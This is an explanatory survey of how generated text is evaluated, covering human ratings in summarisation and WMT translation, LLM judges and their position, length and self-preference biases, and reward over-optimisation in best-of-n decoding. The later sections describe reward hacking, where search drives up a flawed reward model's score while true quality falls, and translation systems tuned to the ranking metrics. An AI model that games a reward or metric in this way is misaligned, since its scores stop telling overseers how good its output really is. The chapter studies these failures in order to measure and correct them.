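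In the main comparisons, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one a Reddit user had written for their own post. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times that size without such training 43% of the time. All models used temperature 0, which the team had found to work better than higher temperatures or top-p sampling, so differences in decoding couldn't explain the result. A study of decoding methods would instead keep the model fixed and vary the decoding.

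The labelers' separate marks for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality help explain these choices. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback beat the models trained without it on all four, most clearly on coverage. It received a perfect overall mark for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written ones. Longer summaries can cover more, and the feedback-trained models had learned to write longer ones. When the researchers adjusted for length, the preference for these models over the human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. The researchers also used human comparisons to check what happened as they optimised more strongly for the reward model's score.

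### Marking errors in translations

In MQM, the error-based grading common in translation research, professional translators highlight each error, label it minor or major, and choose a category such as mistranslation or grammar. Each error adds to a penalty based on its severity and category, and the translators never give an overall score themselves. For example, if a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, a paragraph with one major and two minor errors gets a penalty of 7.

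Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper version. Annotators still highlight errors and label them minor or major, but they skip the categories and then score each passage from 0 to 100. The highlighting is meant to make the scores more consistent, because annotators can see the errors they marked when they choose a score.

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, adopted ESA for most languages in its 2024 translation competition. The organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that ESA separated 114 systems into 59 statistically distinct groups, with about 750 annotations per system. The previous year's method separated the same number of systems into only 37 groups, with about 1,400 annotations per system. They caution that other things had also changed, so ESA may not account for all of the improvement.

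The organisers also checked whether annotators were paying attention. Each batch of 100 passages included 12 in which the organisers had replaced some words with random text. If an annotator didn't score the damaged passages clearly below the originals, someone else redid the whole batch. In the data they kept, 96% of the damaged passages scored lower than the originals. In 2025 the organisers dropped this test as expensive and unreliable. Instead, they gave every annotator for a language the same control task and collected two annotations of each passage.

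Both protocols are better at finding faults than at measuring enjoyment. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, were surprised that literary texts received the highest scores of any type, and suggest that a translation can be free of errors without capturing the author's voice. A researcher who re-marked 40 English-to-Serbian documents also highlighted especially natural phrases. GemTrans, which had ranked between 8th and 9th in the official results, had the largest share of them, at 5.67% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made a fairly large number of errors. One person's judgment of 40 documents isn't much evidence, but it suggests that readers could prefer a translation with many errors. For stories or conversation, a direct question about preference is probably a better measure.

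### How human ratings changed the WMT rankings

WMT ranks systems first with automatic metrics and then with human raters. In 2025 the organizers released the automatic ranking early. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favor systems that rerank candidate translations, for example with MBR decoding. They described human evaluation as more reliable and said it would replace the automatic ranking.

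The automatic ranking combined two metrics in 2024. In 2025, it combined five for most languages, including two LLM judges. The organisers hoped a wider mix would be harder to exploit, but some teams had already used one of the LLM-judge methods to train their systems.

The table shows some of the largest differences between the two rankings. Automatic ranks include only the systems that human raters also scored. Human ranks include the human translation, and are given as ranges where neighboring entries didn't differ statistically significantly. The last column compares each system's human score, out of 100, with the best system's.

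| Year and languages | System | Automatic place | Human rank | Human score (best system) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, English–Japanese | Unbabel-Tower70B | 1 | 7 | 89.7 (91.1) |
| 2024, English–Spanish | Unbabel-Tower70B | 1 | 5–9 | 88.9 (93.4) |
| 2024, English–Czech | CUNI-GA | 4 | 13 | 82.1 (91.6) |
| 2025, English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 (77.0) |
| 2025, English–Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 15–18 | 1.4 (77.0) |
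| 2025, English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 3 | 74.0 (77.0) |
| 2025, English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 (85.8) |
| 2025, English–Japanese | In2x | 2 | 9–16 | 77.8 (85.8) |

In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues think this was probably because its developers used MBR decoding with COMET, a family of metrics that also contributed to the ranking. It was still a strong system. The organisers count every system in the top statistical group as a winner, and it was in that group for eight pairs. In Japanese it fell to seventh place, but the gap was only 1.4 points.

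Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the 2025 automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it using two scoring methods closely related to the organisers' own, but had not used them to steer its decoding. Human raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs.

Another likely cause of the collapse in Egyptian Arabic is that many metrics have no information about which language the translation should be in. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake these metrics would miss. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, however, put the same five systems at the top as the human raters did, although it was itself one of the five. Averaging its scores with the other metrics hid that agreement.

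In2x is a more relevant case, because its developers reported using MBR decoding. It came second in the automatic ranking for both English–Japanese and Japanese–Chinese, but human raters placed it between 9th and 16th for English–Japanese and between 10th and 13th for Japanese–Chinese. Yet Algharb, whose developers used both MBR decoding and a reference-free metric, rose from fourth in the automatic ranking to first in the human ranking for English–Chinese. A fixed penalty for reranking would therefore have corrected In2x's automatic ranking but made Algharb's less accurate.

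Human evaluation at WMT has also depended on the metrics it was supposed to correct. In 2025 the organisers could afford to have people score only about 18 systems for each language pair. They chose these by automatic rank, so people might never have scored a system that the metrics badly underrated. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people score every system except obviously broken ones, to show raters several translations together, and to release no preliminary automatic ranking. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

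Researchers also need human ratings to interpret an automatic scorer's odd results. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a scorer that ranked human-edited translations 1.3 on average, but ranked translations people wrote from scratch 13.3 on average. The edited versions may have been more polished, or the scorer may have favored text that began as machine output. Its developers left the question to WMT's human evaluation.

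The ratings are also useful after the competition. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the 2025 human scores to test how well automatic scorers could pick the best of eight translations. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. For English–Chinese, conventional metrics picked the translation with the highest human score 14% to 18% of the time, and LLM judges that compared pairs did so 14% to 22% of the time. For English–Russian, the best LLM judge reached 37%. The human scores may account for some of the failures, since the score for a single passage often came from only two annotations.

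## The case for a separate judge model

People can rate only a small share of the replies a decoding study produces. A team that tries five settings of a method on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard set of chatbot instructions, has 4,025 replies to compare with a baseline, and twice as many if it adds a second base model. A judge model can compare them all, and it costs little enough that the team can rerun it after every change.

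A separate judge also avoids the most obvious source of bias, which is scoring text with the same model that steered the search. The search inflates the judge's scores only where the judge shares the steering model's errors. A judge can therefore be less accurate than the steering model and still give better evidence, as long as it is wrong about different texts. The case for a separate judge doesn't depend on replacing people, since researchers can run the judge on every prompt and setting and save human raters for the few comparisons that matter most.

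### Three kinds of judge

One way to get a separate judge is to split a set of human comparisons in two, then train the steering model on one part and a second reward model on the other. The two models share no training pairs, though both still learn the habits of the same raters.

A gold reward model can also serve as the judge. This is a larger or better-trained reward model that stands in for human judgment in a simulated experiment. Researchers treat its scores as the truth, so they can label as many texts as they like and measure exactly how far a weaker steering model's scores depart from them. The findings apply to people only to the extent that the gold model's scores match human judgments.

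An LLM judge needs no preference training. The researcher writes the criterion into a prompt and can change it for each task. But the verdict may depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the texts.

### Running a comparison

Suppose an LLM judge compares two of the replies about freezing rice, the practical one about cooling it quickly and the cheerful one that begins "Great question!" The prompt contains the user's question, the criterion and the two replies under neutral labels, with no mention of the decoding methods. The researcher runs the judge five times with the practical reply first and takes the majority verdict, then does the same with the cheerful reply first. A reply wins the comparison if it wins both majorities, and the comparison is a tie if the winner changes with the order. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) likewise combines the two orders into a single win,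 loss or tie for each judge.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probability that the judge gave to each label over four runs, two in each order. If a text gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its final score is 0.65, which keeps some information that a tie would discard.

Sampling the judge repeatedly can't replace swapping the order of the texts. If a judge picks the first text 80% of the time, whatever the texts are, the first text will win 94% of five-sample majority votes, so voting makes the bias worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first text won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

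### How often judges agree with people

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), they found that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. That figure came from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another.

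When a question has a written rule, an LLM judge can agree with human annotators almost as often as they agree with one another. Annotators for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) labelled whether chatbot replies committed a specified violation. They agreed with the LLM judge 86.7% of the time and with one another 88.9%.

Preferences are harder to judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 crowd workers compared arguments about banning single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini matched the majority's choice on 72.0% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. This 16-point gap overstates the judge's advantage over a person, because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's choice. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, 56% agreement between two people would mean that each sided with the majority about 67% of the time, and the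 judge's lead would be only 5 points. A fairer test in the same study compared the judge with each person in turn, using the remaining people as the standard, and the judge did at least as well 84.1% of the time.

A judge model that seems to agree with human raters better than they agree with one another can fall behind them in a fairer comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ratings of commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement with one another was 0.69, and GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.75. The fairer comparison matches each rater against the median of the other five, and there people scored 0.78, higher than GPT-4. Newer judges did worse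 than GPT-4 on this task, with 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.64 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. All three also fell below the human baseline on code summaries overall.

Many of the disagreements involve ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict as people 64% and 65% of the time, respectively, while two people agreed with each other 44% of the time. The models picked the opposite winner from people in 10% and 7% of cases, and two people picked opposite winners in 10%. In most of the other disagreements, only one side called a tie.

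The two judges in that study agreed with each other 82% of the time. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether an article supported its summary and gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. A second LLM judge may therefore share the first one's biases and fail to correct them. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers chatbot replies that contain advertising, the best untrained judges predicted the human label (one text, the other or a tie) only 48% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A majority vote of eight judges was still less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

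These rates vary too much between tasks for a team to borrow one from another study. *DSArena* (2026), which covers data-science agents, has a sensible design for measuring them on a team's own task. Three judges vote on 500 comparisons that people have already decided. The researchers then measure how often the votes match the human decisions on individual pairs and whether they rank the systems in the same order.

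### Alignment-Aware Decoding: a separate oracle

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge model in its experiment. Its method, AAD, uses two versions of a language model, one from before and one from after DPO training on preference data. At each step, AAD discards every token whose probability under the trained version is less than a tenth of the top token's. From the rest, it picks the token whose probability increased by the largest factor in training. For example, the trained version might give "first" a probability of 0.50, "quickly" 0.30 and "off" 0.04, where the earlier version gave them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.01. AAD discards "off" because it is below the cut-off of 0.05, then picks "quickly" because its probability doubled while that of "first" fell.

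For four of their six datasets, Berdoz and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on 90% of the data to score the texts. They used only a tenth of that portion for the DPO training that steers AAD. The oracle was also trained on that tenth, so it isn't fully independent of the DPO training, but it is more accurate than a "picker" reward model trained on the tenth alone. On HH-RLHF, the oracle ranked 70.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 62.4% for the picker.

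In the main results, the picker chose the winner for a best-of-2 baseline. Letting the oracle choose would have favored best-of-n, because the oracle also scored the outputs. Berdoz and colleagues ran that version as a separate test. On two datasets, even best-of-50 had a lower oracle score than AAD. On a third, Skywork, best-of-4 matched AAD but needed about twice the compute. Because this test favored best-of-n, AAD's success is more convincing than a best-of-n win would have been.

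For the Skywork and Nectar datasets, the team used ready-made reward models as oracles and also had GPT-4 compare replies to AlpacaEval prompts. The table shows AAD's win rate against greedy decoding from the same DPO-trained model.

| Base model | Skywork, by oracle | Skywork, by GPT-4 | Nectar, by oracle | Nectar, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 72% | 76% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 78% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
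| Qwen 0.6B | 66% | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen 4B | 74% | 75% | 85% | 54% |

The two judges give similar scores on Skywork. On Nectar their scores differ by 22 to 40 points, and for the smallest model they favor different methods. Neither judge steered the decoding, so using a separate judge isn't enough to establish which method is better. One possible cause of the gap is that the Nectar oracle and the steering model were trained on the same dataset, although the same is true of Skywork.

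Forty human raters also made 502 comparisons of replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork. They preferred AAD to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, a smaller lead than AAD had with either automatic judge. They ranked best-of-2 last of the five methods, while the oracle ranked it third. The lower rankings are uncertain because there were so few comparisons, but the raters and both automatic judges all ranked AAD first.

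### Using a judge to detect over-optimisation

A separate judge can also show when to stop optimising. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill in the tokens over many steps. At each step, their method adjusts the token probabilities several times to raise a reward model's score. They scored the finished texts with that reward model and with LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a larger judge that was not used for steering, though most of their reward models also came from the Qwen family.

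On two of the three prompt sets, the reward and the score from LMUnit, the outside judge, both improved as the number of adjustments per step rose from one to three or four. Beyond four, LMUnit's score fell sharply. On the third set, the reward rose until about five adjustments, so a team that looked only at the reward could have chosen a setting with a much lower LMUnit score.

A separate judge can also help show whether a gain in reward is large enough to matter. In one test, the best reward among four samples was 5.11 with ordinary best-of-4 and 5.70 with the new method. The score from LMUnit, the separate judge, rose from 4.02 to 4.04, a difference within the margin of error. The scales differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but LMUnit's scores give little reason to expect that readers would notice the improvement.

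### Known biases and their remedies

Rearranging the prompt doesn't reliably remove position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) compares prompts with the article before the summaries and after them, and neither layout gave the fewest order-dependent verdicts for every judge. The size of the bias also depends on the judge. On the main criteria for research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89% of its verdicts after a swap and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80%. The direction can vary even for one model. GPT-4o-mini favored the first text in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but leaned strongly towards the second in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries. A fixed correction would therefore fail, and the usual remedy is to show the judge both orders every time.

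Swapping the order of the texts leaves few real preferences when a judge chooses mostly by position. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a judge from Google's Gemma family that favored the first position in about 88% of its choices. A test with two identical texts may not reveal position bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges rated identical plain texts as ties in both orders, but order affected their verdicts when one text displayed citations.

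Length bias matters for decoding because searching for high rewards may produce longer replies. The standard remedy is a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both texts were equally long. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%. That probably overstates the benefit, because the Arena ranking they used had also been adjusted for style, including length.

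Reward models used as judges can be biased against wordy answers as well as toward them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, along with wrong answers. An older model favored the wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates wordy from concise answers and removing it. When the reward models chose among 64 replies to the same prompt, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04.

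They had less success with style. The rewards correlated with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing, and the same kind of correction didn't work well on such complex biases. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found a larger effect for a version of Gemma 2 that had already been trained on preferences. They calculated its win rate against GPT-4o-mini under each of five reward models, then compared the results with the win rate implied by human votes on Chatbot Arena. For the worst reward model, the gap was at least 32 percentage points. Their remedy adds a constant to the overrated model's scores until the win rates match, then retrains the reward model on the corrected preferences. This requires human votes on the system being corrected, which a new decoding method won't have.

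Estimates of self-preference vary with the method. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. But a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for such errors, measured self-preference fell by 99% on a set of mathematics problems, though it remained clear on multiple-choice questions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5's raw scores were 0.86 points higher for its own texts than for others', and Grok 4.3's were 0.67 points lower for its own, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

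The usual precaution is to choose a judge from another developer. When *AgentLens* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge of coding agents built on those two models, the average score changed by about 4% of the full range and the winner stayed the same. Another option is to rotate several judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), a single judge disagreed with a five-judge panel about the best model roughly half the time, however many samples it gave, while rotation nearly eliminated the disagreement. Rotation brings the result closer to the panel's average, which may or may not match human judgments.

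Self-preference matters less when two decoding methods use the same base model, since a judge biased toward that model's prose will score both higher. A bigger problem is a judge that shares the steering model's preferences, because only the steered method searches for text that satisfies them.

### Why one baseline may not be enough

Studies often compare every method with one fixed baseline and rank the methods by win rate. This ranking can be wrong even with a perfect judge. Suppose methods X and Y each answer ten prompts, and the judge ranks their replies and the baseline's as follows.

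| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Y | X | Baseline |
| 3 | X | Baseline | Y |
| 3 | Baseline | Y | X |

On ten prompts, X does better against the baseline than Y does, beating it on seven while Y beats it on four, but Y beats X on seven. The judge was consistent on every prompt, and the cycle appears only when the prompts are combined.

Real judges also introduce cycles, preferring one text to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found cycles on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most common among systems of similar quality, as decoding methods that share a base model often are.

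Xu, Ruis and colleagues then ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their direct comparisons evenly. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo looked stronger when Claude 3 Opus was the baseline.

Comparing every pair of models, rather than each model only with a baseline, and fitting a Bradley-Terry score to all the results raised the correlation with the human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. For 20 models, this takes 190 pairings instead of 19, but a study of four decoding methods, including the baseline, needs only six instead of three.

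## Does the reward score still track human preference after decoding has maximised it?

Choosing texts for a high reward score usually yields better texts at first. But the score overstates the improvement, and if the search continues long enough, the texts can get worse while the score keeps rising. How soon this happens depends on the kind of errors made by the reward model guiding the search.

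### How much of the gain is real

The steering score is s = q + e, the sum of a text's true quality and the steering model's error. Suppose q and e are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so with best-of-16 the chosen text's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of any given score:

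E[q | s] = s/2

The chosen text's true quality therefore averages 1.25. Its score is 2.50 higher than that of a typical base-model text, and half of that gain is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for when quality q and error e are normal variables. The real share of the gain is Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)) for any n. This share is 80% if the standard deviation of the error is half that of quality, and 20% if it is twice that of quality.

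The steering score also inflates win rates. By that score, the best of 16 texts beats a fresh text from the base model 94% of the time (16 times in 17), but by true quality it wins only about 83% of the time. The steering model in this example ranks two random texts correctly 75% of the time, close to the accuracy of the ARGS reward model on human-labelled pairs.

In this model, expected quality always rises with n, because a higher score means higher expected quality and drawing more texts raises the expected top score. An evaluator who relied on the steering score would be right that a larger n helps but would overestimate how much.

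### What makes quality fall

The reward score can stop tracking quality when its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a method that accepts only texts scoring above a cut-off, as that cut-off rises. Best-of-n with a very large n works in much the same way. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the accepted texts eventually returns to the base model's level. This happens because extremely high scores come from huge errors far more often than from superb texts, so such a score is almost no evidence of quality. With light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, average quality keeps rising for as long as better texts exist.

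Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 short texts from Meta's Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normal. That suggests the model's errors are light-tailed, though the researchers couldn't observe the errors directly. Their optimistic result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that real errors are.

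If the reward model's errors are independent of text quality, best-of-n can't do worse on average than the base model, however heavy the errors' tails, because a better text is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Best-of-n can fall below the base model's average quality only if the texts overrated most by the reward model used for selection are worse than average, which a single rare fault can cause.

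Suppose one reply in 100 opens with "Great question!" and never answers it. Its true quality is −1, but the steering model gives it a score of 8, far above any ordinary reply. The other 99% follow the normal model. Best-of-n then returns a faulty reply whenever its n drafts include one, which happens 15% of the time at n = 16 and 47% of the time at n = 64.

| n | Score, no fault | Quality, no fault | Score, with fault | Quality, with fault |
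|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 5.54 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.00 | −1.00 |

With the fault, quality peaks at about n = 15, and by n = 1,000 almost every reply is faulty. A team that looked only at the steering score would miss the problem, because the score rises faster with the fault than without it. Researchers often call this kind of over-optimisation "reward hacking". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, notes that choosing the top-scoring reply can lower quality if the reward model is flawed.

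Real reward models have faults of this kind. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested its reward models on posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries led the 1.3-billion-parameter model to score the altered version higher 66% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about a quarter of the time, but it was biased toward longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time.

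### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Researchers often measure the strength of a search by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This is the average, over texts the search produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the search and its probability under the base model.

The earlier formula for best-of-n follows from how the method selects texts. Let u be a text's rank by steering score among everything the base model might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes a text of rank u that many times likelier. Among the chosen texts, log u averages −1/n, which gives

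KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The formula is exact if no two texts can tie, and otherwise gives an upper bound.

The formula doesn't include the steering model, so best-of-16 moves 1.8 nats from the base model whether the steering model's scores are perfect or random. KL therefore measures how strongly a method selects, but not how well. The density also limits the damage, because best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. A fault in one base-model text in 1,000 can appear in at most 1.6% of best-of-16 outputs, but in up to 63% of best-of-1,000 outputs.

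### What human raters saw

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes two experiments in which people rated summaries as the researchers optimised harder for a score. Only one of them tests a decoding method, best-of-n, because the other changed the model's weights.

In the training experiment, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, to adjust a summariser's weights to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They varied the penalty to produce models optimised to different degrees against an early version of their reward model. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

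Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually predicted and actual preference were anti-correlated. The researchers published samples from a model that had moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with only 14 and 18 nats for their final models.

The best-of-n experiment sampled n summaries of each post, up to 2,048, from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had learned only from human-written summaries. It then selected the summary that scored highest on one of three reward models or on ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Human preference for ROUGE's choices peaked at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower level, than for any reward model's choices. The results also suggest that ROUGE's choices got worse much faster after the peak. ROUGE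 selected worse summaries than the reward models even though it compared each one with a human-written summary of the same post, which wouldn't be available in normal use.

Even best-of-2,048 moves only 6.6 nats from the base model, much less than the training runs. This doesn't prove that decoding is safer, because labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved the model further. The reward reached seems to matter more than the distance moved, and best-of-n may avoid the worst results mainly because it raises the reward slowly.

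The researchers also found that their larger reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model without feedback training, and 62.3% of the time on pairs from a feedback-trained model of the same size. Agreement among the labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4% (standard error 5.9 points). The reward model's results show that accuracy on ordinary text can be a poor guide to accuracy on optimised text. They don't show that optimisation had made the reward model less accurate, because the pairs had probably become closer in quality.

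The team kept collecting labels as its models changed. The training data for the final reward models included comparisons of summaries that an earlier reward model had chosen by best-of-n, with n up to 512, so the new models could learn from summaries that the earlier one had overrated. A decoding team that freezes its reward model at the start doesn't get this correction.

### A gold reward model in place of people

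Human ratings cost too much to trace these curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with scores from a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and ran best-of-n with each one as the steering model. They could then compare each model's score with the gold score at any n.

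The steering score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score's gain over the base model closely fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly improvement turns into decline. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict the gold score up to n = 60,000. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The results for reinforcement learning fitted a different formula, d(α − β log d).

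The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that d. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak. If the gold score peaked at n = 19, for example, best-of-n would lose its whole advantage over the base model at about n = 8,000. Increasing n from 19 to 64 would lose only part of the gain.

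If the errors were independent and normal, as described earlier, both scores would grow roughly in proportion to d for large n, and β would be close to zero. A clearly positive β therefore means the errors are worse than random noise. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search finding texts unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

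Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A stronger base model made little difference to over-optimisation. When the researchers replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter base model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the replies started out better and improved less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the steering and gold scores was nearly the same.

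KL divergence is less useful for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and reached a much larger one before over-optimising. So even if best-of-n is safe at 4 nats, reward-guided decoding may not be. Plotting the gold score against the steering score made reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

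The experiment can't show where human preference would have peaked. Gao and colleagues note that their design omits any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. If the gold model scores long replies too highly, its score may keep rising after people have started to prefer shorter ones. The steering models were trained on its labels and came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors with it. The formula also predicts a decline without limit, but a win rate can't fall below zero.

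### Finding the peak for a particular model

The term *winner's curse* comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. It defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more optimisation lowers true quality, and for best-of-n this point is a value of n.

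Their method uses the ranks from the KL calculation. If r(u) is the average true quality of texts of rank u, the expected quality of best-of-n is the average of r(u) weighted by n × uⁿ⁻¹. A team that knows r(u) can therefore calculate the expected quality for every n without running the search each time.

Suppose that r(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰. Quality then rises with the steering score up to about the 89th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the top. The average of uᵏ among the chosen texts is n/(n + k), so expected quality is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20). It is 0.48 at n = 1, peaks at 0.75 at n = 8 and falls to 0.51 at n = 1,000.

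Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as n grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their claim that any bounded measure of quality must follow one of these patterns is too broad. For example, if r(u) = u − 0.8u⁵ + 0.2u⁵⁰, expected quality peaks near n = 3, falls until about n = 45 and then rises again. If quality rises and then falls with the steering score, as in the earlier example, expected quality can have only one peak.

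Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the best n from a set of texts that have both steering scores and true-quality scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n texts at random but favours those with higher scores. A setting controls how strongly the scores affect the choice, so a team can select less aggressively without changing n. In their experiments, a gold reward model provided the true scores, and the steering models were small reward models trained on its preferences. In some runs, the steering model was so unreliable that it was best not to use it.

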